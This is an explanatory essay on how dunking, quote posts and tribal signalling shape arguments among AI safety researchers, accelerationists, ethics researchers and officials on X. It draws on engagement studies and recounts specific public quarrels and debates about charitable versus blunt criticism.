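# Dunking, tribalism and discourse norms among AI safety researchers on X

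## What is dunking, and why does X reward it?

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. They publish papers and advise governments, but much of their arguing, with outsiders and with one another, happens on X, the social network called Twitter until July 2023. A common move in those arguments is the dunk, a public put-down written to entertain one's own side rather than to persuade the target. It is usually a quote post, which shows someone else's post to one's own followers with a comment above it. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) define dunking as "mocking or denigrating one's enemies", and mention that Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, had publicly expressed concern about its popularity on the platform.

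The people arguing fall very roughly into several camps. AI safety advocates argue publicly that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, and call for research, regulation or a halt. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, has funded much of their work. Accelerationists want to build AI as fast as possible, and some call themselves "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism. AI ethics researchers concentrate on the harms that existing systems cause. The other camps are the staff of AI companies and the government officials who decide what those companies may do.

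Many people fit none of these groups, or fit two at once, such as a company researcher who fears the company's own product. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, treat the supposed split between "ethics" and "alignment" people as a caricature. They describe each stereotype, then ask where the two groups really differ. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, on Schneier on Security, describes three groups. Qureshi (2026), introducing an interview with Jasmine Sun about AI's factions, adds "AI populists", who see AI as another way for corporate elites to gather power and who attend protests against data centres.

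### How a quote post works

In an invented example, an engineer named Ben posts, "Every new model was going to be the dangerous one, and nothing has happened. Maybe update?" Ana, a safety researcher with 40,000 followers, thinks he is wrong.

Ana could reply: "Which predictions do you mean? The ones I'd defend are about systems nobody has built yet." Or Ana could quote Ben's post and write above it: "Man falling past twelfth floor reports no problems so far."

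The reply and the quote post contain nearly the same argument, that a quiet stretch tells us little about what comes at the end of it. But the reply includes a question for Ben, who could answer it and perhaps win the point. The quote post instead presents Ben as an example to people who already think Ben is wrong.

Replies and quote posts also reach different people. Soon after the quote feature arrived in April 2015, *Quote RTs on Twitter* (Garimella, Weber and De Choudhury, 2016) described replies as appearing only in the home feeds of people who followed both parties. A quote post is an ordinary post, so it could go to everyone who followed its author. Ana's 40,000 followers could therefore see her joke, but Ben's followers wouldn't unless they also followed Ana, Ben answered, or the feed showed it to them later. So Ana's followers judge the exchange first, before anyone has pointed out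 that Ben was asking a fair question.

That verdict takes the form of likes and reposts, and these do two jobs. They tell Ana that the joke landed, which is a reason to make another. They also carry it further: each repost shows it to a new set of followers, and engagement is what X's software looks for when it chooses posts for the "For You" feed, the default one. X published the current code on January 20, 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. The accompanying notes from X describe a feed that mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from everywhere else, and ranks the lot with a model that predicts engagement. Among the predictions that X lists are the chances of a like, a reply, a repost and a click. The score is a weighted combination, something like

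score = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(reply) + w₃ · P(repost) + w₄ · P(click) + …

where each w is the weight that X gives to that kind of response. A furious reply is still a reply. If Ben's friends do find the joke and pile in to object, they may well help to spread it.

Garimella and colleagues compared the reach of quote posts and replies, using posts from January to September 2015 that involved 192 American political accounts, each with at least 100,000 followers. Quote posts earned an average of 2.24 reposts and 2.56 likes, while replies earned 0.21 and 0.56. Follower counts probably explain some of that gap, because the study also found that people who used quote posts had more followers to begin with. But they seem unlikely to explain all of a tenfold difference in reposts.

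None of this makes quote posts inherently hostile, and data from 2015 suggest they were less hostile than replies. Garimella and colleagues paid people to compare quote posts and replies with the posts they responded to. The raters saw disagreement in 4.2% of quote posts and 28.9% of replies. Among those containing swear words or words about death, they judged 58% of quote posts and 66% of replies to be insults. But the quote feature was only months old, and the researchers warned that its use might not have settled.

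Later work finds more signs that quoting is critical or hostile. *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (2024) reports that people who quote Joe Biden or Elon Musk almost never repost them, which is consistent with people reposting to endorse and quoting to criticise. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) followed people who posted on both Twitter and the rival network Gettr, and found their tweets more toxic when they mentioned accounts that attract a high proportion of quotes. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024) describes a control on Bluesky, another rival, that lets users detach their original post from someone else's quote of it. The control is meant to reduce the risk of dog-piling, where a crowd of accounts goes after one person.

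### What the platform spreads

The largest study of whether attacking the other side gets posts shared is by Rathje and colleagues, who analysed 2,730,215 Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted the words in each post that referred to the author's own political side or to the opposing one (politicians' names, or labels like "left-wing"), and tested how well those words predicted sharing after controlling for factors like follower numbers. Each word about the opposing side raised the odds of sharing by 67% on average, an effect about 4.8 times as strong as that of negative emotional words.

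The results were starkest for Congress on Twitter, where each out-group word multiplied retweets by 2.13 for Democrats and 2.80 for Republicans, while words about their own side cut retweets by 25% and 15%, respectively. Out-group words drew mockery as well as anger. On Facebook, they more than doubled the number of "haha" reactions to posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets.

These are correlations, and a word about the other side isn't necessarily an insult. Share counts also don't show whether X's software promotes hostile posts or people choose to follow hostile accounts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) designed an audit to separate these two explanations in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the top ten posts the ranking algorithm would have shown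 each user, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts that user followed. They then asked the users about every post, in shuffled order.

Compared with posts in the plain chronological feed, the algorithm's picks expressed more hostility towards political opponents, by a modest 0.24 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual spread of scores), and more anger, by 0.47. Among political posts, the rise in anger was 0.75. Readers came away feeling worse about the other side, and said they wanted the algorithm's political picks less than the political posts in the chronological feed.

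The software may not be solely to blame. Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed built from what users said they wanted. It was less hostile, almost entirely because it removed attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. People who dislike a nasty feed may still like their own side's dunks.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, ran a ten-day experiment on X during the 2024 American election campaign, which 1,256 volunteers completed. A browser extension reordered their feeds as they read. It showed some people fewer posts that a language model had marked as strongly hostile or antidemocratic, and showed others more, while control groups saw their usual feed. People who saw fewer such posts became 2.11 degrees warmer towards the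 opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers equate each shift with about three years of change in American partisan feeling, but both estimates are uncertain, with margins of error that stop just short of zero. Anger changed by about five points out of 100 while people were reading, but that effect had gone by the final survey.

One result in that experiment cuts against the simple story. Adding or removing hostile posts made no significant difference to how much people liked, reposted or used X, and the hostile posts drew no more engagement than milder political ones. That sits awkwardly beside the 67% figure. One way to square them is that talking about the other side is what pays, and extra venom adds little. A joke like Ana's would then do as well as a tirade, maybe better. (The posts that Piccardi and colleagues moved around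 were also a good deal darker than the average dunk, since a post had to show at least four of eight warning signs, such as support for partisan violence or for undemocratic practices.)

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the feed as X ran it. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. The median post had 933 likes in the algorithmic feed and 40 in the chronological one. Posts by political activists were more common in the algorithmic feed, and posts by news organisations were less than half as common. Switching feeds had no detectable effect on how much people disliked the other party. But users who moved to the algorithmic feed followed more activist accounts, and the increase was entirely in conservative ones. Users who later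 went back to the chronological feed tended to keep following the accounts they had.

X promotes popular posts heavily, its ranking has favoured hostile ones, and the effect on users' lasting feelings looks small. The first two findings matter most for someone deciding what to post. A researcher who sees careful threads get little attention while one-line put-downs spread has a reason to write put-downs, even without becoming any angrier.

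Hostility also seems to spread within a conversation. *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* (2022), a study of more than 85,300 Twitter conversations, found that when the first reply to a toxic post was also toxic, later replies tended to be toxic too. *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2023) analyzed 89.6 million tweets by 43,151 politically engaged users and found that those who interacted with a wider range of political views posted more toxic content. Users' positions on the left–right spectrum made little difference. The best predictor of a user's toxicity was the toxicity of the accounts they interacted with. This evidence is again correlational, but it is relevant to the AI argument, where the camps interact constantly, including through quote posts.

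All of that research concerns party politics. The nearest large study of hostility over AI looks at a different site. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, dating from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to June 2026. Twenty-one of the communities exist to support, oppose or debate AI; the other four discuss AI in general. After discarding deleted and near-empty posts the researchers had 335,647 left, and they used a language model to label each as toxic or not, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make a reader want to leave. (The model agreed with human labels fairly well, though about a quarter of the posts it flagged in the test sample were ones the humans had passed.)

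In communities devoted to the conflict over AI, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in general communities. In pro-AI communities, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI, while in anti-AI communities 46.5% attacked people who support it. In the general communities, most of the abuse was aimed at AI systems and companies. Pro-AI communities had a higher rate of toxic posts than anti-AI ones (35.6% against 29.1%), but rates varied so much from one community to the next that the difference could be due to chance.

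The study covers Reddit, and mostly disputes over AI art and AI-generated content in communities such as DefendingAIArt and ArtistHate, so its figures don't describe AI safety researchers. AIDangers, the community whose name comes closest to the safety debate, supplied about 2% of the posts from the conflict communities. Zhang and colleagues do show that disputes over AI can sustain this sort of hostility between groups, and that the hostility is concentrated where people have sorted themselves by side.

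### Why opinion on AI becomes a badge

Tribalism means judging claims and people by which camp they belong to, and using opinions to show membership. The opinions that show membership well divide the audience and fit in a few words. Saying that bridges should stay up, for example, can't show which side someone is on, because everyone agrees.

Whether AI development should go faster or slower depends on many separate questions, including how soon very capable systems will arrive, how hard they will be to control, whether a pause could hold across borders, and how delay would harm the sick. A thoughtful person's answers might not clearly favor either side, but a mixed view is harder to fit in a display name than "e/acc" (effective accelerationism). A p(doom), the probability that someone gives to AI causing a catastrophe, fits too. It began as a way of being precise, but it also lets people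 sort each other at a glance.

The central dispute also can't be settled soon, though smaller ones, such as what the next model will be able to do, are settled all the time. An accelerationist would expect Ben's quiet years, but so would Ana, whose warning was about systems that don't exist yet. Ben can fairly object that a forecast isn't worth much if no quiet year ever counts against it, and Ana can fairly answer that waiting for decisive evidence means waiting until the disaster happens. Without a result to check, neither has to concede, and onlookers have little to judge by except who sounds like a member of their own group.

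In a discussion of calls to pause AI, Richard Ngo, a safety researcher then working at OpenAI, described how this goes wrong. Groups that are trying to do good, Ngo wrote, tend to pick a virtue loosely connected with good results and "signal the hell out of it until it stops being correlated." Ngo thought this had already happened with pessimism in AI safety and with optimism among accelerationists. One example was whether safety researchers should pay for ChatGPT. Their subscriptions are a trivial sum to OpenAI, so in Ngo's view people who agonise over the question are mostly thinking about what the purchase would signal. That seems too quick as an account of everyone who declines to pay. Some people just don't want to fund something they believe is dangerous and never mention it, though the motives of those who post about it are harder to judge.

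## What have the main quarrels been, and how did people behave in them?

### Accelerationists against safety advocates

The accelerationist optimism that Ngo thought had turned into a signal began on X in May 2022, when a pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism". The name was a jab at effective altruism. Jezos later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Know Your Meme traces the first posts to May 31 and June 1, when another user boasted of having "just invented a new philosophy with the boys". The movement grew in Spaces, X's live audio rooms, and through manifestos on the newsletter platform Substack.

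The quarrel was over whether fear of AI should slow its development. Jezos and Bayeslord, two pseudonymous founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc), took a milder position than their reputation suggested, and both said they supported efforts to align AI with human welfare. Bayeslord told people to stop posting that they didn't, then added that e/acc wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". Accelerationists also called their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. In March 2023 the musician Grimes told the founders in a Twitter Space, "You are freaking people out", and warned that they were driving people to agitate for regulation.

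Safety advocates weren't always gentler. On a forum for effective altruists, someone asked for critiques of e/acc that were "intellectual & morally serious". One contributor had heard Jezos argue in a Space that the universe tends to increase entropy (roughly, disorder) and that people should therefore help it along. The contributor fairly objected that something isn't good just because the universe does it, but also called Jezos's philosophy "weak and cowardly" and unmasculine, while admitting that some readers might find this uncharitable. Another contributor advised ignoring e/acc because it had no political or social power. Someone pointed out in reply that the president of Y Combinator, a leading startup investor, now identified with it.

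Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist. By then the account had 67,100 followers, according to Studio Dirt. Early in 2024 Verdon debated Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. Leahy challenged accelerationist claims about markets and argued for regulation, while Verdon warned against too much legislation and central control. They clashed, but a long conversation lets each person ask follow-up questions, which is hard to do in a quote post.

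On LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, one commenter worried that a "culture-war-like tribal conflict dynamic" was setting in on the safety side too. The commenter wrote that it could damage the community's sanity and perhaps future AI policy. LessWrong's members had mostly kept out of earlier culture wars by not responding to provocation. This one was harder to stay out of because they cared about the subject and about what outsiders thought of it. The commenter suggested that people posting on X correct a bad argument aimed at their opponents whenever they would correct the same argument aimed at their friends.

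A second commenter thought people should leave X, and cited the film *Don't Look Up*, in which a scientist loses her temper on television and helps doom the world as a result. A third downvoted that comment because a film isn't evidence. This was a small example of what the first commenter had asked for, which was that people correct others on their own side.

### AI ethics against AI safety

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on AI more powerful than GPT-4. More than a thousand people initially signed it, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. Some of the sharpest objections came from AI ethics researchers. The letter cited a paper on the dangers of language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, who replied that the letter ignored harms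 already under way, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. They agreed with some of its recommendations, including watermarks for AI-generated media, but thought fearmongering and hype overshadowed them.

In May the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement warning of the "risk of extinction from AI". The New Atlantis reports that some onlookers grumbled that the big labs were courting government to achieve regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the companies they regulate. Safety advocates could answer that a warning may be true even if it's convenient for the people giving it, and that working to prevent extinction doesn't require ignoring exploited workers. The ethics researchers could answer that public attention is limited and the statement had just taken a lot of it.

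Bristow and colleagues proposed that same year that people drop the two-camp picture. For the pause letter, that means asking separately how likely extinction is, which harms deserve attention first, and whether companies should have to label AI-generated media. Gebru and her co-authors disagreed with the letter on the first two questions and agreed with it on the third. Gebru also didn't fit a two-way split because she was as hard on accelerationists as on the letter, calling the accelerationists "absolutely bonkers" and complaining of their "fanaticism + god complex". The drawback of the proposal is that separate questions take longer to write and read than an attack on the other camp.

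### Quarrels among people worried about AI

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI alignment researcher at MIT, wrote on X that LessWrong's alignment community seemed "intentionally designed to prevent people with different intellectual commitments" from taking part. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, disagreed. Hadfield-Menell posted a new thread on each of five days, and more than a dozen other people joined in.

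Hadfield-Menell's first example was an economist who had posted a theoretical result on LessWrong, of the form "if x, then y", and got many complaints that x was false. Habryka asked for a link. Hadfield-Menell refused because it would identify the economist, and Habryka guessed that the story was "largely misrepresentative". So Hadfield-Menell gave an example from his own work.

In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and several colleagues, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, published a paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). This is a mathematical model in which a robot tries to serve a person's goals without knowing what they are, and has to learn them from what the person does. Hadfield-Menell meant it as a language for describing alignment problems. By his account, he never said CIRL solved alignment, but LessWrong readers spent the next ten years telling him, at his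 lab and at conferences, that it didn't.

Habryka replied that LessWrong had more than 100 posts about CIRL and that he had spent over 50 hours on it himself. He said readers were responding to Russell, who had promoted the idea to the public as much closer to a solution. He also couldn't find any comment on the site in which Hadfield-Menell had tried to correct them. Hadfield-Menell said he had stayed away because he could see how the site treated academics.

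Much of the argument was about what counts as someone's idea. Hadfield-Menell wanted people to judge the paper by its own claims, while Habryka thought it normal to use anything the authors had said anywhere. Each rule suits a different question. A careless talk by a co-author can't make a theorem false, but it's relevant to whether people should spend years building on the theorem.

Lawrence Chan, who had worked in the same lab as a PhD student, gave the most useful account. Chan confirmed that Hadfield-Menell had explained the distinction in person several times, and regretted never having written it up. Chan thought LessWrong users had engaged with CIRL a lot but not very charitably, and that the typical commenter probably hadn't read the paper. But Chan also recalled academic reviewers making much the same mistake about related papers, which weakens Hadfield-Menell's claim that the problem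 was specific to LessWrong.

Tempers got worse as the days went on. Hadfield-Menell summed up Habryka's position as "actually, it's good you felt unwelcome b/c you deserved it". Habryka called such summaries strawmen and suggested an ideological Turing test, which means describing an opponent's view well enough that the opponent accepts the description. Hadfield-Menell instead explained his own field's norms.

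Habryka then spent more than an hour writing a long reply, the most conciliatory post of the week. He conceded that Hadfield-Menell's version of CIRL had received little attention, and that many people had probably made some kind of mistake about it. Hadfield-Menell objected to the opening point, about how far academics really follow the norms he had described, and said he hadn't read the rest. Habryka wrote, "Wow, man, you really do seem like a dick."

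Other readers did learn something. One participant, who had formed a poor opinion of the lab from Russell's public statements, decided to look at its work again. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, divided LessWrong into varied active users, an older core and a "mob" that defers to the core. Kulveit thought the criticism applied most to the mob and hardly at all to the active users, and Hadfield-Menell said this made sense.

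Kulveit had also linked to a dismissive LessWrong comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, as an example of what newcomers face. The comment's score went up after the link appeared on X, and Kulveit guessed that this was "mostly for tribal reasons".

Probably few people followed all of this as it happened. A conversation on X splits whenever two people answer the same post, and many readers said they had missed key parts. A LessWrong member later gathered the threads onto one page of about 27,000 words, which left out an earlier day of argument and many of the replies. One day's thread opened with Hadfield-Menell's summary of Habryka's position, so anyone who started there first read a version that Habryka rejected. One participant applied Hadfield-Menell's opening charge to X itself, writing that it seemed even more "intentionally designed" to prevent good conversation between people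 with different commitments.

A separate dispute on LessWrong was about Habryka's manners. He had objected to the way Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist and AI safety advocate, behaves on X, and quoted several of Miller's insults, including "sociopathic ghoul". A critic answered that Habryka did much the same. In an argument over a blog post against eating honey, Habryka had called both the post and people who shared it unquestioningly "completely insane". The critic said the discussion had been calm and friendly until Habryka arrived.

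The critic then did a quick search for swear words in Miller's roughly 80,000 posts and found one "fuck" outside a quotation, aimed at the Singularity, the hypothetical moment when machine intelligence surpasses ours. Habryka had posted about a sixteenth as much but had sworn more often, frequently at people. Habryka asked what swearing had to do with anything and argued that saying "fuck them" is far less aggressive than telling someone about the "deep, dark, bitter pit" where their soul should be.

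Habryka seems right about the swearing. A count of swear words is easy to check, but it measures vocabulary, and people can insult someone's character without swearing. That doesn't excuse Habryka's own posts, since calling people insane is a remark about the people. His accusation that Miller had made "calls for violence" had less support. Another commenter searched and found Miller mostly speaking against violence. Habryka wasn't persuaded, but he then produced posts that he described as "blurring" aggressive speech and physical violence, which is a weaker accusation.

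The same commenter defended a "fuck them" that Habryka had aimed at two researchers who left the research group Epoch to found an AI startup. The commenter wrote that such strong language usually shows that someone cares about a thing under threat. Someone replied with the concern that "insiders" always get this benefit of the doubt and "outsiders" don't. The commenter agreed that this was worth watching for, and added that people who dispute the community's basic premises have to be painstakingly polite to get a hearing, a burden that others mostly don't see. Hadfield-Menell made a similar complaint. Habryka did invite his critics to have a neutral third party compare his posts with Miller's, which would be a better test than quotations chosen by either side.

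### Officials join in

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, shared on X his essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), which was based on a conference speech. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds that they are real creatures. Clark said he was optimistic about the technology and also "deeply afraid". He urged the industry to listen to the public, and he urged the public to force companies to share data about jobs, mental health and misaligned systems.

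David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", put a comment above Clark's post (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Ana put a comment above Ben's post in the same way in the invented example, but Sacks, unlike Ana, could shape federal policy.

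Sacks's comment didn't dispute anything in the essay, which doesn't discuss state laws, but it had some basis in Anthropic's lobbying. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company had opposed a federal attempt to bar states from regulating AI for a decade, and was the only major AI lab to back SB 53, California's transparency law. To show regulatory capture, Sacks would have needed to show that the rules favoured Anthropic over its smaller rivals, but his post only asserted that they harmed startups.

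Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Reid Hoffman, whose investment firm had a stake in Anthropic, was less conciliatory. On X, he called the company "one of the good guys" and criticized unnamed labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist". Sacks called Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and Musk, who ran a rival lab, endorsed Sacks in one word. Hoffman replied that Sacks clearly hadn't read the post.

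Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, shared one of Sacks's posts and extended the criticism to an "AI safety industrial complex". He argued that the EA and AI safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left and was angry about losing influence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long statement rebutting what he called inaccurate claims. The statement also praised Vice President JD Vance's recent remarks on AI, Nolan reports.

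The next clash was over a military contract. Anthropic wanted to bar the Pentagon from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted access for every lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already promised in a January 2026 speech that the department's AI "will not be woke", as Angelo (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to 'woke AI' startup Anthropic*.

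On February 27 Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The post, which Peacock (2026) reproduced in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*, accused the company of "duplicity" cloaked in "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and later used the pun "defective altruism". It used the movement's name as a label for Anthropic's side, although the movement had no part in the contract.

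Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) kept to the contract and the law. It explained the two exceptions, promised to challenge any designation in court, and didn't mention effective altruism. Hegseth's post had said that, effective immediately, military contractors could not do business with Anthropic. A government lawyer later conceded in court that the post had no legal effect, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*.

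The formal designation followed in March, and courts have disagreed over it. In August a federal judge in California ruled it unlawful, writing that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (quoted in Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority found that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security tasks.

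On the Effective Altruism Forum, several people enjoyed Hegseth's attack. One said they had "never been more proud" to belong to the movement, and another joked about having counted 13 lies in the post. A dissenter replied that effective altruism already had a public relations problem with about half of American politics, and that comments like these were making it worse. The dissenter thought AI alignment didn't have to be a partisan issue.

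## Should safety researchers answer with charity or with sharp criticism?

The dissenter who scolded other effective altruists for enjoying Hegseth's attack thought their jokes could drive away AI safety's allies. Other safety advocates worry more about sounding too mild. Advocates have argued about this at length, mostly on LessWrong, and part of the difficulty is that "charity" means several things.

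### Charity, steelmanning and the ideological Turing test

Charity usually means interpreting an opponent's words in the most reasonable way they allow. Steelmanning means answering the strongest version of an opposing argument, even if the opponent never stated it. To pass the ideological Turing test, which Habryka proposed to Hadfield-Menell, a person must describe an opponent's view in a way the opponent would accept. According to Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, Bryan Caplan named it after the original Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human.

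In *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, Bensinger (2022) treats what someone believes as a question of fact, which "charity" confuses with the aim of being friendly. Someone trying to be kind may credit an opponent with a better argument than they have, and then misunderstand what they do next. Steelmanning can do the same, because it replaces a mistaken claim with a different one, leaving the mistake uncorrected. It can also annoy the person it is meant to flatter. Bensinger quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who found that "steel-man" versions of his arguments rarely resembled his views.

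Bensinger also noticed that "uncharitable" is a convenient accusation on Twitter, since people can make it and leave the conversation without pointing to any misreading. He would rather people kept discussions civil, tried to pass each other's ideological Turing tests, and were "nicer and also ruder".

Davis thinks Bensinger has this backwards. Davis couldn't pass the test for Islam or extrasensory perception, doesn't have time to learn how, and sees no great harm in that. Davis also doesn't want critics to have to pass a test before they point out a mistake, because that would make it harder for them to help. But Davis thinks a truth-seeker naturally repairs an opponent's argument. If a criticism is faulty but a repaired version exposes a real weakness, rebutting only the faulty version teaches nothing.

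A reader of Bensinger's post described a case that supports Davis. The reader had argued about free will with a religious person for more than an hour before learning that the other person agreed with the main point but disliked the wording. An early steelman would have saved most of that time. But a reader of Davis's reply pointed out that people leave out arguments that seem too obvious or too long to explain, so an outsider's improved version may be weaker than the one the opponent has in mind.

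Another reader suggested steelmanning when discussing a position and using the ideological Turing test when discussing a person, which seems about right. Someone trying to work out whether AI is dangerous needs the best opposing case, whoever thought of it, while a quote post about Ben needs to represent Ben's own view accurately.

Friends can tell each other "you're being stupid here" and take it as help because they know they're on the same side. Most of the audience on X are strangers, who don't have that assurance. But charity can be wasted on people arguing in bad faith. One reader had seen people "tie themselves in knots" looking for a reasonable interpretation when the simplest explanation was that the other side was lying.

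### One hostile post, answered several ways

Suppose that Ana, the safety researcher from the earlier example, publishes a report on a new AI model. It finds that the model gives useful help with cyberattacks when its safeguards are off. Carl, an engineer at the company that built the model, posts: "She never even ran it. Doomers invent results because fear pays their rent." ("Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for people who think AI may cause human extinction.)

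Ana could dunk on him: "For Carl's sake, our next report will have pictures." Her followers would enjoy that, but anyone who hasn't read the report still wouldn't know whether she ran the model.

Or she could be charitable: "I think your worry is that switching off the safeguards makes the model look worse than it is in normal use. That's fair, and we should have said more about it." This is kind, and the worry deserves discussion, but Carl didn't raise it; he accused her of making up data. Ana has answered a more reasonable complaint than his, and some readers will think she has partly admitted to fraud.

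Ana could reply bluntly: "This is false. We ran the model 400 times, and page 9 lists every result. You've accused us of fraud. Please correct it." This is much harsher than the charitable reply, and Carl won't like it, but he can check its claims about the report. Ana doesn't guess why he posted. She also doesn't imply, as the joke about pictures does, that he failed to read the report, which she can't know.

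Now suppose Ana writes, "I have a lot of respect for Carl, and it can't be easy to see results like these clearly when your salary depends on the product." She is courteous, but like Carl, she explains away an opinion by pointing to the money behind it. Bluntness and unfairness are separate faults, so making an unfair post more polite doesn't make it fair.

In the discussion of a LessWrong post called *OpenAI employees, now is the time to stop doing good work*, someone wrote that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was talking as if humans were "just meat computers that eat too much food compared to silicon". A reader followed the link and found a technical point about energy use, with nothing "remotely as inflammatory" in it. A defender of the line answered that the reader was ignoring what Altman's argument implied, and added, "There's a reason why some dunks on him got over 10k likes."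 The point about implications may be a good argument, but the likes show only that people enjoyed the dunks.

### The case for restraint

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who has spent most of his career on AI risk, asked for more empathy and "less vilification of OpenAI" in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023). ("X-safety" is short for existential safety, the effort to prevent human extinction.) OpenAI had released its products widely and talked publicly about the dangers, which gave critics plenty of material. Critch thought that by attacking the company they were "shooting the messenger". He expected other companies to learn to say less, so the world would know less about the risk.

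Critch believed that rudeness had already done harm. He said many safety advocates were "incredibly rude" to Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher at Facebook (now Meta), between about 2015 and 2020. Critch had once found LeCun's views on AI thoughtful but by 2023 thought them much worse, and he blamed many of LeCun's opponents for lowering the quality of the discussion around him. This is one person's recollection, and LeCun might have hardened his position anyway as the argument intensified.

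One objection is that a company building something it calls dangerous deserves some harsh criticism. Critch would probably agree, since he wrote in the same post that Microsoft should probably be banned from training large AI models because of its "reckless deployment". He wanted people to choose which companies to criticize based on how those companies behaved, and he thought they were choosing OpenAI because it was easy to quote.

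Critch (2026), in *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, went further and described a causal chain from promoting enmity to conflict to catastrophe. He uses "promoting enmity" to mean drawing attention to hostility between groups in ways that make that hostility more likely. Someone can do this without lying or hating anybody. His examples range in intensity from privately telling an unconnected colleague that two leaders hate each other to announcing to one of the leaders, in a high-profile post, that the other "hates you and wants to destroy you".

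Critch distinguishes enmity from conflict, because people in conflict may still be looking for an arrangement that suits them both. Enemies generally stop looking. In the extreme case, Alice becomes convinced that Bob wants the exact opposite of whatever she wants:

U(Bob) = −U(Alice)

where U is how much each of them values an outcome. If that were true, any deal that was better for Alice would be worse for Bob by the same amount, and they would have nothing to negotiate. Real rivals nearly always have some interest in common, such as staying alive. But if Alice believes the equation, she won't go looking for it.

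Critch's public example came from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Yudkowsky had told Hegseth on X that the leaders of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch didn't think they would. He was also struck that none of the top replies asked whether promoting enmity between military leaders and AI developers was helpful.

One reader reread Yudkowsky's post and concluded that it was addressed to political leaders in general, telling them that Altman now looked less important "because you, politicians, crushed his competitor". On that reading, Yudkowsky was warning politicians about a group that already saw them as an obstacle. That's a fair correction about the audience, but it is no evidence for the toilet paper line, which is a claim about what several people would do if they had the power.

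The same reader made the best objection to Critch's chain: enmity is often one-sided. If A already treats B as an enemy and B hasn't noticed, B may be worse off for staying friendly. Another reader added that A has no reason to negotiate while A can attack without consequences, so fighting back might get A to negotiate. Critch agreed that warning people about their enemies can help them. But he thought that Yudkowsky, who had criticised both Hegseth and Anthropic's chief executive across several posts, was stirring up both camps. The first reader conceded that even a justified warning has a drawback, because once both sides are hostile it gets harder for B to show A where A has gone wrong.

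Others worried about honesty. One reader pointed to what looked like a personal feud between Altman and Dario Amodei. Governments hold AI summits, and researchers draw up safety plans, on the assumption that the heads of AI companies can work together about as well as other executives do. If everyone who knows otherwise keeps quiet to avoid promoting enmity, the planners will misjudge how well these leaders can cooperate. Critch was asking people to think about "how much, how often, and where" to mention hostility, not to lie. They could still tell the planners about the feud, or even publish a careful account of it, but they would be choosing their words by something other than whether they are true. The reader thought that even a little of this could turn people against the speaker.

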